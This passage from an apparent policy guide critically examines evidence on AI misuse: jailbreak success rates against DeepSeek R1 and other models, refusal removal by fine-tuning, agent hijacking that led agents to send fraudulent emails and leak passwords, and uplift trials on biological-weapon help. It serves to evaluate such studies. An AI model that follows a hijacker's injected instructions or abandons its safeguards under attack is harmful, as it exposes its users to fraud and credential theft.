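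Testers may also try each request several times. When Gade and colleagues allowed three attempts at each request, the refusal rate of their modified model fell from 2.11% to zero. Zou and colleagues checked eight answers per request from Google's PaLM 2 and counted a success if any complied, but ran GPT-4 and Claude on settings meant to give the same answer every time. Real attackers try again, so repeated attempts are a fair test, but comparing models requires the same number of attempts for each.

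Long conversations raise the same problem. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models and found that the models ranked differently when the attack ran over several messages instead of one. They concluded that a success rate from single-message attacks may be "an insufficient basis for safety and security decisions".

A result also depends on how the answers are graded. Software that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" is cheap, but it counts a vague or evasive reply as a success. Gade and colleagues used it for AdvBench. For their own list of 783 requests they used a better method, paying three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. The three disagreed in only 3% of cases. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers and compared its verdicts with those of human raters.

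None of these graders tested whether the instructions worked. An answer can comply fully and still be useless. When Gade and colleagues asked their modified model for a scam email, it wrote a letter from a bank director about a dead tycoon's unclaimed millions, a scam already familiar to most people who use email. A human rater scored the model's answers for usefulness and on average placed them between "moderately" and "very" helpful, but this was one person's impression from reading them. Finding out whether an answer helps someone do harm requires an uplift experiment.

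The last thing to check is how much harmful help the attacker could have obtained without the attack. Lermen and colleagues included this baseline, but people who cite them seldom mention it. The original Llama 2 models refused nearly everything when asked plainly, but only 35% to 55% of requests under a simple jailbreak. Fine-tuning lowered refusals to about 1%, so it added much less than the fall from almost total refusal suggests. Gade and colleagues found that a free "uncensored" version of Llama 2, which other developers had already published, refused 13% of the AdvBench requests. For a claim about open release, the baseline also has to include closed models under the same attack.

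### Cisco's 100% for DeepSeek R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Cisco announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania had jailbroken the model with a "100% attack success rate". They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a widely used list covering cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal or harmful activities, and ran an automated attack with each. The assessment cost less than $50. They used software to detect refusals, with some human checking.

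Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that protects companies' AI systems. The blog post mentions it and recommends that businesses buy such protection from third parties. The table compares R1 with three of the other models in the test.

| Model | Success rate | Requests out of 50 | Figure reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 100% | 50 | Cisco |
| Llama 3.1 (open) | 96% | 48 | Futurism |
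| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 36% | 18 | Capacity Media |
| OpenAI o1 (closed) | 26% | 13 | SecurityWeek |

R1 failed on only two more requests than Meta's Llama 3.1, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-4o was also tested, and readers who had seen Cisco's chart complained in the comments that it had done little better, with one putting "ChatGpt" at 86%. The results therefore don't divide neatly between Chinese and American models, or between open and closed ones. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be chance, even though with only 50 requests o1's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%.

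The 100% also has a margin of error. If R1's true refusal rate for such requests under this attack is *r*, the chance of seeing no refusals in 50 is (1 − *r*)^50. That chance is about 61% if *r* is 1%, about 8% if *r* is 5%, and 2.5% if *r* is 7.1%. Since 2.5% is the usual cut-off for a two-sided 95% confidence interval, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate from zero to about 7%. (A one-sided limit gives about 6%.) A model that refuses 7% of the time under attack is still easy to jailbreak, so the correction matters only for the claim that R1 "never" refuses.

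Cisco counted an attack on R1 as successful when the model gave an "affirmative answer". It published no measure of whether the answers were correct or better than a web search, so even a larger sample would not have shown how much harm R1 could do. The 50 requests also varied in seriousness, but the percentage counted misinformation and weapons equally.

The figure is also weak evidence of what criminals gain from the release of R1, because someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and doesn't need a jailbreak. A jailbreak rate matters more to a business that offers the model to customers. According to Futurism, Cisco vice-president DJ Sampath told Wired that jailbreaks in important systems increase liability and "business risk".

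Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but the experiment did not test this. A test would have needed to compare similar models that DeepSeek had trained in different ways. Llama 3.1 also scored almost as badly, though it came from a company with far more money to spend. One commenter raised a simpler possibility, that DeepSeek put little work into refusals.

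### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models more broadly eight months later. NIST's announcement of 30 September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes 19 sets of tests on three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). R1-0528, an updated version of R1, was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but under a common jailbreak it responded to 94% of "overtly malicious requests", compared with 8% for the American models.

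CAISI's evaluation supports Cisco's basic finding. The two teams used different attacks and different versions of R1, and both got past its refusals almost every time. But the results for American models differed greatly between the two tests, probably in large part because the teams chose different models. Cisco included Llama 3.1, while most of CAISI's American models were recent closed ones.

The announcement gives one figure for the American models together, so it does not show how gpt-oss, the only one with open weights, compared with the others. It also doesn't give the number of requests or explain the grading, so anyone relying on the 94% will need the full report for both. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges from CAISI's tests with public jailbreaks: 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. Ticong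 also writes that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. That can hardly be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose developers have not released the weights. If CAISI used those two through the companies' services, some of the difference may come from filters outside the model.

The other much-quoted number concerns a different danger, the hijacking of agents (models that carry out tasks using tools such as email). NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker's instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. The victim in these cases is the person using DeepSeek, so the result is a good reason for an office to be careful about giving the model access to its email, but it doesn't show whether releasing the weights helps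 criminals. The ratio also leaves out the underlying rates. Ticong gives one pair of rates, 37% for R1 and 4% for the American models, for attempts to steal security codes.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, made the most detailed objections. Hartford publishes "uncensored" open models, and so has a stake in the argument, and called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of the criticisms are better than that phrase suggests:

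- CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama or Mistral. This is the best of the objections, given Cisco's 96% for Llama 3.1. Hartford overstates it, however, by writing that there was no comparison with other open models at all, since gpt-oss was one of the four.
- Some of the tests were private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. That is a real cost, but private tests also stop developers from training a model on the questions, and CAISI used public ones as well.
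- CAISI found no hidden spying software in the weights. The announcement does not claim that it did, so this answers the rumours that followed the evaluation and leaves the jailbreak result untouched.
- Using DeepSeek's app sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy does not. Hartford is right that a warning about "DeepSeek" should say which of these it means.

Hartford also attributes the jailbreak result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. That may be the reason, but by offering it Hartford accepts that the result is correct.

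### How the two results spread

Cisco published its results on a Friday, and by Sunday Fortune (2025) was reporting that R1 had failed every test, "providing misinformation, recipes for chemical concoctions, cybercrime instructions" and more. Cisco had claimed only that R1 answered affirmatively, but a reader of the article would naturally assume that the recipes worked. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* says that rival models' guardrails blocked the malicious prompts, but also reports that o1 answered 26% of them and Claude 36%.

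*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument. It warns that DeepSeek's design lets users alter its safety mechanisms and that weak safeguards leave it "particularly vulnerable to jailbreaking". Only the second problem is specific to DeepSeek, because users can alter the safety mechanisms of Llama and gpt-oss just as freely.

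Even the specialist press misreported CAISI's findings. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, attributed the 94% and the 12-fold difference to DeepSeek's "most current" model, but both figures are for R1-0528, and V3.1 was newer. MeriTalk also understated DeepSeek's relative cost, writing that its models cost 35% more than a comparable American one. NIST had said that the American model cost 35% less, which makes DeepSeek about 54% more expensive (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

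MeriTalk reported caveats that the announcement left out. CAISI had called its results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" in its measurements, and said that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other. The official message was much less cautious. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction saying the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models in general.

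Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, went further in the NIST announcement, saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so its results cannot support a warning about all the others, which include Mistral AI in France.

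## Reading a result about help with biological weapons

Legislators most want to know whether a model's answers would help anyone make a biological weapon, which an attack success rate cannot show. To find out, researchers have to give people a task and measure uplift, meaning how much better they do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

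### Why the control group needs the internet

Suppose twenty people who have never repaired a car spend an afternoon with a chatbot, and twelve of them manage to change the brake pads. This experiment can't show whether the chatbot taught them better than a free video would have, because no comparison group used a video instead.

Researchers could instead recruit forty people and randomly assign twenty of them to use the chatbot. The other twenty, the control group, do the same task with the internet, the same tools and the same amount of time. If twelve people succeed with the chatbot and eleven succeed without it, the chatbot made little difference, however good its answers looked. The assignment has to be random because people who volunteer to use a chatbot may also be more patient or better with their hands.

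The control group needs internet access because a real attacker has it. Otherwise, help that a search engine could have supplied would be counted as the model's contribution.

### How many people a trial needs

A well-designed trial can still miss a real effect if too few people take part. Suppose 10% of people can do a task with the internet alone and 20% can do it with a model as well. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula then gives the number of people per group:

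n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The middle bracket, 0.25, reflects how much the results vary by chance. The last term, 0.01, is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. The answer is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people in each group.

With 25 people per group, a trial would detect this doubling only about one time in six. If the model raised the success rate only to 15%, the trial would need nearly 700 people per group. Trials that score participants instead of passing or failing them can often use fewer people, but a handful is rarely enough.

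Recruiting on this scale is hard. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports 527 usable teams from more than 7,000 people invited. The teams were spread over four types of weapon and three experimental conditions, an average of about 44 teams for each combination.

### Two exercises without a control group

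The first widely cited study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), came from a class at MIT. Students and instructors without scientific training worked in three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour to ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and described how people might obtain them.

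No group tried the same task with a search engine alone, and nobody did any laboratory work. The study is described in the methods section as "a qualitative classroom exercise". Yet according to the abstract, language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" once scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little laboratory experience. A legislative aide who read only the abstract would not know how limited the evidence was.

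The exercise also had very little to do with open release. The groups used several chatbots, including GPT-4, Bing, Bard and some open models, and the paper does not compare the open models with the closed ones. It recommends outside testing before release, filtering training data, and screening DNA orders.

Four months later, several of the same researchers tested an open model directly. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. The participants spent one to three hours asking two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, making their pretended bad intentions as obvious as possible. The first was Meta's ordinary chat version. Another developer had removed the second version's refusals, and Gopal and colleagues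 had trained it further on virology papers.

The ordinary version almost always refused, and the modified one nearly always tried to help. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, though the researchers judged that one came very close.

This study compared only the two models with each other. It shows that a model without refusals answers blunt questions that the ordinary model refuses. Three other groups reported the same finding that month. The study does not show how much the modified model helped beyond web search, because every participant had both a model and the web. The researchers had compiled the checklist of necessary information from public sources. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the modified model about it and found that it could answer, but they already knew what to ask.

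Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. Both the conclusion and the proposals depend on how capable later models turn out to be, which an afternoon of testing Llama 2 could not measure.

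### Two trials with a control group

RAND ran the first public study with an internet-only comparison group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play attackers and write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Of the 12 main teams, four had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

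The plans averaged 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. RAND's figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model. The models may therefore have helped a little, but the trial was too small to tell. A large benefit looks unlikely. Even an effect at the top of the range would raise the average plan's score only to about 4.3, and no team's plan reached the 7 needed to count as satisfactory.

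This study, which people who favour open release often like, supports their case less than it seems to. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The result therefore partly reflects safeguards that users of an open-weight model could remove.

Mouton and colleagues later added a team with jailbreaking experience, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of any plan. That score is hard to compare with the others, because fewer judges scored the plan and they did so without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team seemed, from its chat logs, to have succeeded mainly by reading scientific papers carefully, and who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

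The report wrongly gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent, an error that would look bad in a speech. The correct figure is about 0.017 percent, which is still tiny but roughly 170 times as large.

The second trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), appeared at the end of the same month. Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks, and the experts who graded the answers did not know which came from participants with access to GPT-4.

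The biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version. The research version resembles an open model whose refusals someone has removed, so the biologists' result is more relevant to open release. But the trial can't show whether the biologists gained more because of their training, their version of the model, or chance.

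### From "no significant difference" to "no effect"

The data do not support the words "at most" in OpenAI's summary. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. A result that is not statistically significant does not set an upper limit on the effect.

The result also depended on a statistical choice. OpenAI's researchers compared the groups on several measures and tasks, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold would be 0.5%. They reported in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

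Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the criticism that followed. The critics had a point, because the correction guards against false alarms, and in a safety test a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI says so in the same document. But dropping a correction after seeing the results is no better, since researchers could pick whichever analysis gave the answer they wanted. It is better to name one main measure before the trial starts.

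Accounts of these results soon left out the qualifications. An internet forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, but OpenAI had found a small positive difference and could not tell whether it was real. The post also said RAND had shown that language models have no effect on people's ability to "make bioweapons", although RAND's teams had only written plans. According to Walsh, RAND itself announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group. He thought this might overstate RAND's findings.

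Both trials supported an argument for open release. OpenAI's researchers found that dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected, and suspected that laboratory access and skill were bigger obstacles. If they are right, a model that only supplies information adds less risk than someone reading its answers would think.

### How a classroom exercise came to support a policy paper

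In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, partly because they could help with biological weapons. A writer using the name 1a3orn then looked up every source the paper cited on biological risk and published the results as *Propaganda or Science*.

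1a3orn checked whether each source showed that models provide information people couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. A person who wants an atomic bomb, for instance, can read the physics in a library but will struggle to obtain the uranium.

None of the sources did well. Some were background papers about chemistry software and laboratory robots. Others came from AI companies, and 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statement was the best of these because it did compare models with the internet. After experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two or three years, a forecast that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave to Congress. But Anthropic had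 not published the data, so outsiders could not check its judgement.

The hour-long MIT exercise was the only experiment on whether language models help people with biological weapons. GovAI's paper cited it twice. The paper also cited an essay on the possible dangers of AI in biology and a statement from a biosecurity meeting, but both cited the same exercise, so the three apparent sources all traced back to one classroom exercise. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks, had also cited it to support the claim that AI "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism".

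1a3orn also found claims that had become stronger when repeated. GovAI's paper said that GPT-4 could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds". The nearest passage 1a3orn could find in OpenAI's document referred only to "some biochemical compounds that were publicly available online".

The Llama 2 study by Gopal and colleagues was not part of this chain, though it is easy to confuse with the MIT exercise because the two share several authors. It appeared while 1a3orn was writing, too late for GovAI to have used it, and 1a3orn reviewed it as an extra case. It cites and relies on GovAI's paper, which had itself relied on the MIT exercise.

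1a3orn's best argument was that none of the cited experiments could have found that open models were safe. An experiment in which people only ask a model for dangerous information can produce more or less alarming answers, but it can't show that a search engine would have done just as well.

### The authors' reply and other objections

A co-author of the Llama 2 study replied under the post in a personal capacity. The co-author agreed that a control group with only a search engine would have "substantially increased the methodological rigor". The team had considered one before the experiment and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

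The author did not concede the point about future models. In the reply, the author argued that language models are more useful as cheap expert tutors than as libraries, because they can explain a method and help when it goes wrong. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and said that those who would not should explain why weapons research should be different.

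1a3orn answered that most laboratory questions sound innocent and that closed models answer them too, so restricting open models would not deprive people of a tutor. This is the marginal risk argument again, which is good as long as closed models do answer such questions. The paper's forecast is also reasonable, but the Llama 2 experiment does nothing to support it, and people could have made the same forecast without the 17 participants.

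1a3orn also overreached in places. 1a3orn wrote that GovAI's paper argues for banning powerful open models, but commenters pointed to a footnote stating that the paper does not claim existing models are too risky. 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but complained that the paper used facts about distant models to support recommendations for the present. A co-author of the paper agreed that the criticism of its biological sources was valid.

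The accusation about money was weaker. 1a3orn noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had supported many of the organisations in the chain, and suggested that it might have been paying for material to cite in footnotes. Someone at another organisation it funded replied that they could recall only one project there that Open Philanthropy had initiated. 1a3orn also liked a paper arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making such weapons, and its author worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy had funded too. The funding was a good reason to check the studies, but the missing control group would have been just as serious a flaw whoever had paid for them.

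A harder objection is that researchers in this field sometimes withhold evidence because publishing it might help an attacker, so the public evidence may be weaker than what they know. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret evidence should be especially careful with the evidence they do show, and should pay critics to examine their work. That seems right, and a legislator can ask for both. A committee that can't see the data can at least ask whether there was a control group and how many people took part.

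### What changed in 2025

Peppin and colleagues drew on four early studies, including the MIT exercise and the RAND and OpenAI trials, and reasonably concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. But they first posted their review in December 2024, before the companies began to describe their newest models differently in 2025.

Anthropic had run longer trials with novices on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), these trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies called this a precaution, and neither claimed to have proved that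 its model would enable a novice to make a weapon.

These decisions are better evidence than Anthropic's 2023 statement, because a company has little commercial reason to call its own product dangerous and pay for extra safeguards. A sceptic can reply that such warnings also advertise the product's power and make free rivals look reckless. The size of the trials is another reason for caution, since Zhang and colleagues write that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

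RAND also published a more alarming paper. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from a series of examples that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. The paper isn't a reversal of RAND's 2024 report, because different people wrote it, about newer models and with a different method. Its examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but not how much better the model's users would do than people with only the internet, and the title's claim of increased risk depends on that comparison.

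GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to fill a different gap, between a test score and the danger to the public. It estimates the risk of an attack from historical cases, experts' judgements and the frequency of comparable events. The main estimate assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack.

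Anyone who quotes the resulting risk has to state that assumption too. An increase of ten percentage points is also the effect in the sample-size example above, so a trial with about 200 people per group could test something close to it, but no trial has done so yet.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Two preprints from February 2026 come much closer to answering the question that the early papers claimed to answer. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because one measured laboratory work and the other measured work at a computer.

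*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using language models. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the extra safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

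The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%).

Because so few people succeeded, the confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks proved far harder, and the researchers calculate that at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

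According to the abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" completion of the procedures. That fairly describes what was observed, but the main result can't rule out an increase that most people would call substantial.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. The researchers later combined all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

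Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with access to models thought less of the models at the end than near the beginning. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to build a laboratory or buy supplies, and they did the tasks separately, not as one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, though the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

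Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, tested novices at a computer on difficult biology questions and longer problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

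Only 57 people took part in the study. Ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with models and without them, while the other 47 mostly did one long task each. A fourfold improvement can mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%, so anyone quoting the ratio should also give the underlying scores.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what the researchers call ample time. The result therefore does not show that a beginner with a chatbot knows more than a virologist.

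Nearly 90% of the participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Most of the models were closed. If closed models already answer such questions, releasing an open model that answers them adds less to what people can already learn. The models also often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so people who learn to use them better may gain more.

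*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital work than physical work. Both trials fit that pattern. For example, a model can help a great deal with understanding a paper, but a person whose cell cultures keep dying may need practice.

### The early claims against later evidence

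The table sets five early claims beside what researchers knew at the time and what they have found since.

| Claim | Evidence when made | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to untrained people (Soice and colleagues, 2023) | An hour in a classroom, with no control group | Still unsupported for laboratory work: with newer models and a laboratory provided, 4 of 77 novices finished the core tasks |
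| Llama 2 significantly raised the risk from non-experts (a common reading of Gopal and colleagues, 2023) | None; one of the authors agreed that it did not follow | Still unsupported; the later trials tested much stronger models |
| Future models will help novices (Gopal and colleagues, 2023; Anthropic, 2023) | Expert judgement, and data that Anthropic did not publish | Much stronger for work at a computer; uncertain for laboratory work |
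| Planning an attack is beyond what language models can help with (Mouton and colleagues, 2024) | 12 teams and two models, one of which often refused | Out of date; it was about models from summer 2023 |
| GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" (OpenAI, 2024) | 100 people, enough to detect only very large effects | Never established as an upper limit, and GPT-4 is obsolete |

The third claim has held up best, but in 2023 it was still a forecast, and witnesses should have presented it as one. A witness who now cites Zhang and colleagues for the same claim has much stronger evidence, provided the claim is limited to answering questions and solving problems at a computer.

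Both 2026 trials compared people using leading models, nearly all of them closed, with people using only the internet, so neither measured what open release adds. The best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by months, so they are probably at least as capable as the mid-2025 models in these trials. To measure the marginal risk of open release, researchers would need three groups: one with only the internet, one that also has closed models with their normal safeguards, and one that has an open model without refusals. The difference between the last two groups would be the best estimate of what release adds. Detecting a difference as small as ten percentage points would again require a few hundred people in each group.

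## Tracing a claim through hearings, letters and bills

Legislators rarely read an uplift trial. They hear one sentence about it from a witness, or read one in a footnote or an aide's memo. That sentence usually omits the number of participants and the lack of a control group. An aide can look for the original only if the sentence names it.

### How evidence gets in

Hearings are the most visible route. The committee chair invites most of the witnesses, and the other party can usually invite some. Each witness submits a written statement, summarises it aloud in a few minutes and then answers questions. The two versions can differ, and journalists tend to quote the spoken one, so anyone checking a claim should read both.

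Researchers and lobbyists often brief legislators' staff in private, and the staff turn what they hear into questions, speeches and letters. A legislator's letter to a company can put a claim on official letterhead before anyone has testified to it. Once a bill exists, committee staff write an analysis that summarises what supporters and opponents argue, often in those groups' own words. An argument's inclusion in the analysis doesn't mean that the staff checked it.

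Federal courts are stricter with experts than congressional committees are. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a federal judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. The judge can ask whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it. Congressional committees have no such screening. Their members can ask follow-up questions, send written questions after the hearing and invite a witness who disagrees, but nothing requires them to. Witnesses often testify under oath, which discourages lying but does little to prevent sincere overconfidence.

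Inviting witnesses from both sides helps most when each side has to address the other's evidence. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, found that the two sides seldom cite the same research. They examined the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Only 5% to 6% of those papers were cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side.

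Tran and colleagues shorten this to "only 5%", which makes the partisan divide sound worse than it is. A paper with a single citation can't be cited by both sides, so the share would be low even if party made no difference, about 12% to 13% by Furnas and colleagues' calculation. Among papers with at least two citations, the share was 31.1% in Congress, compared with an expected 58.7%, and 20.5% among think tanks, compared with an expected 50.6%. The overlap is roughly half what it would be if party didn't matter. A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, gives a similar result, 6.70% against an expected 14.08%.

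Differences in subject explain only part of the gap. In one example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, they had only one in common, because the first focused mostly on who gains from a higher wage and the second on how many jobs are lost. Witnesses in the dispute over open weights can easily rely on different evidence in the same way, with one citing tests of models whose refusals were removed and another citing trials in which models made no measurable difference.

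The data end in 2021, before the dispute over open weights began. For committees, they record which party was in control, not who cited the paper, so a paper cited by a Republican's witness before a Democratic chair counts as Democratic. The dispute over open weights also doesn't divide neatly by party. One of the first official challenges to open release was written jointly by a Democrat and a Republican.

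### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak and what it had done since. The footnotes to their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) list nine sources: five news articles, a Europol report, and Meta's own announcement, model card and research paper. None measured what people could do with LLaMA that they couldn't do without it.

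Three of the senators' statements don't match the headlines in their own footnotes:

- They wrote that pornographic deepfakes of real people feature women "96% of the time". The headline of the cited article says that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, which is a different statistic. The article also dates from 2019, three years before the release of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator they were discussing.
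- They wrote that Stanford had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, because of incorrect and troubling answers. The headline also gives rising costs as a reason.
- As an example of possible abuse, they wrote that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The headline says only that people were trying to use it to get more matches.

The senators' main technical claim has no footnote. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while posing as someone's son, and that LLaMA wrote it. This is plausible, since Meta had released LLaMA as a research model without the refusal training that OpenAI gave ChatGPT. But the senators didn't say who ran the test, how many times, or which version of LLaMA they used, so nobody can check it. The test also shows only that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, not that it would help fraudsters,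 most of whom can write such a note themselves.

Other parts of the letter are better supported. The senators were right that LLaMA would remain available to criminals whatever Meta did. They also described sexual images that people had made with Stable Diffusion, a harm for which Kapoor and colleagues later found considerable marginal risk. They acknowledged that people had misused ChatGPT, which is closed, for malware and fraud, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models.

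The senators wrote only that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". They inferred this from how little the company had published. At a hearing the next month, Blumenthal said without qualification that Meta had put out the first LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk", but he gave no new evidence.

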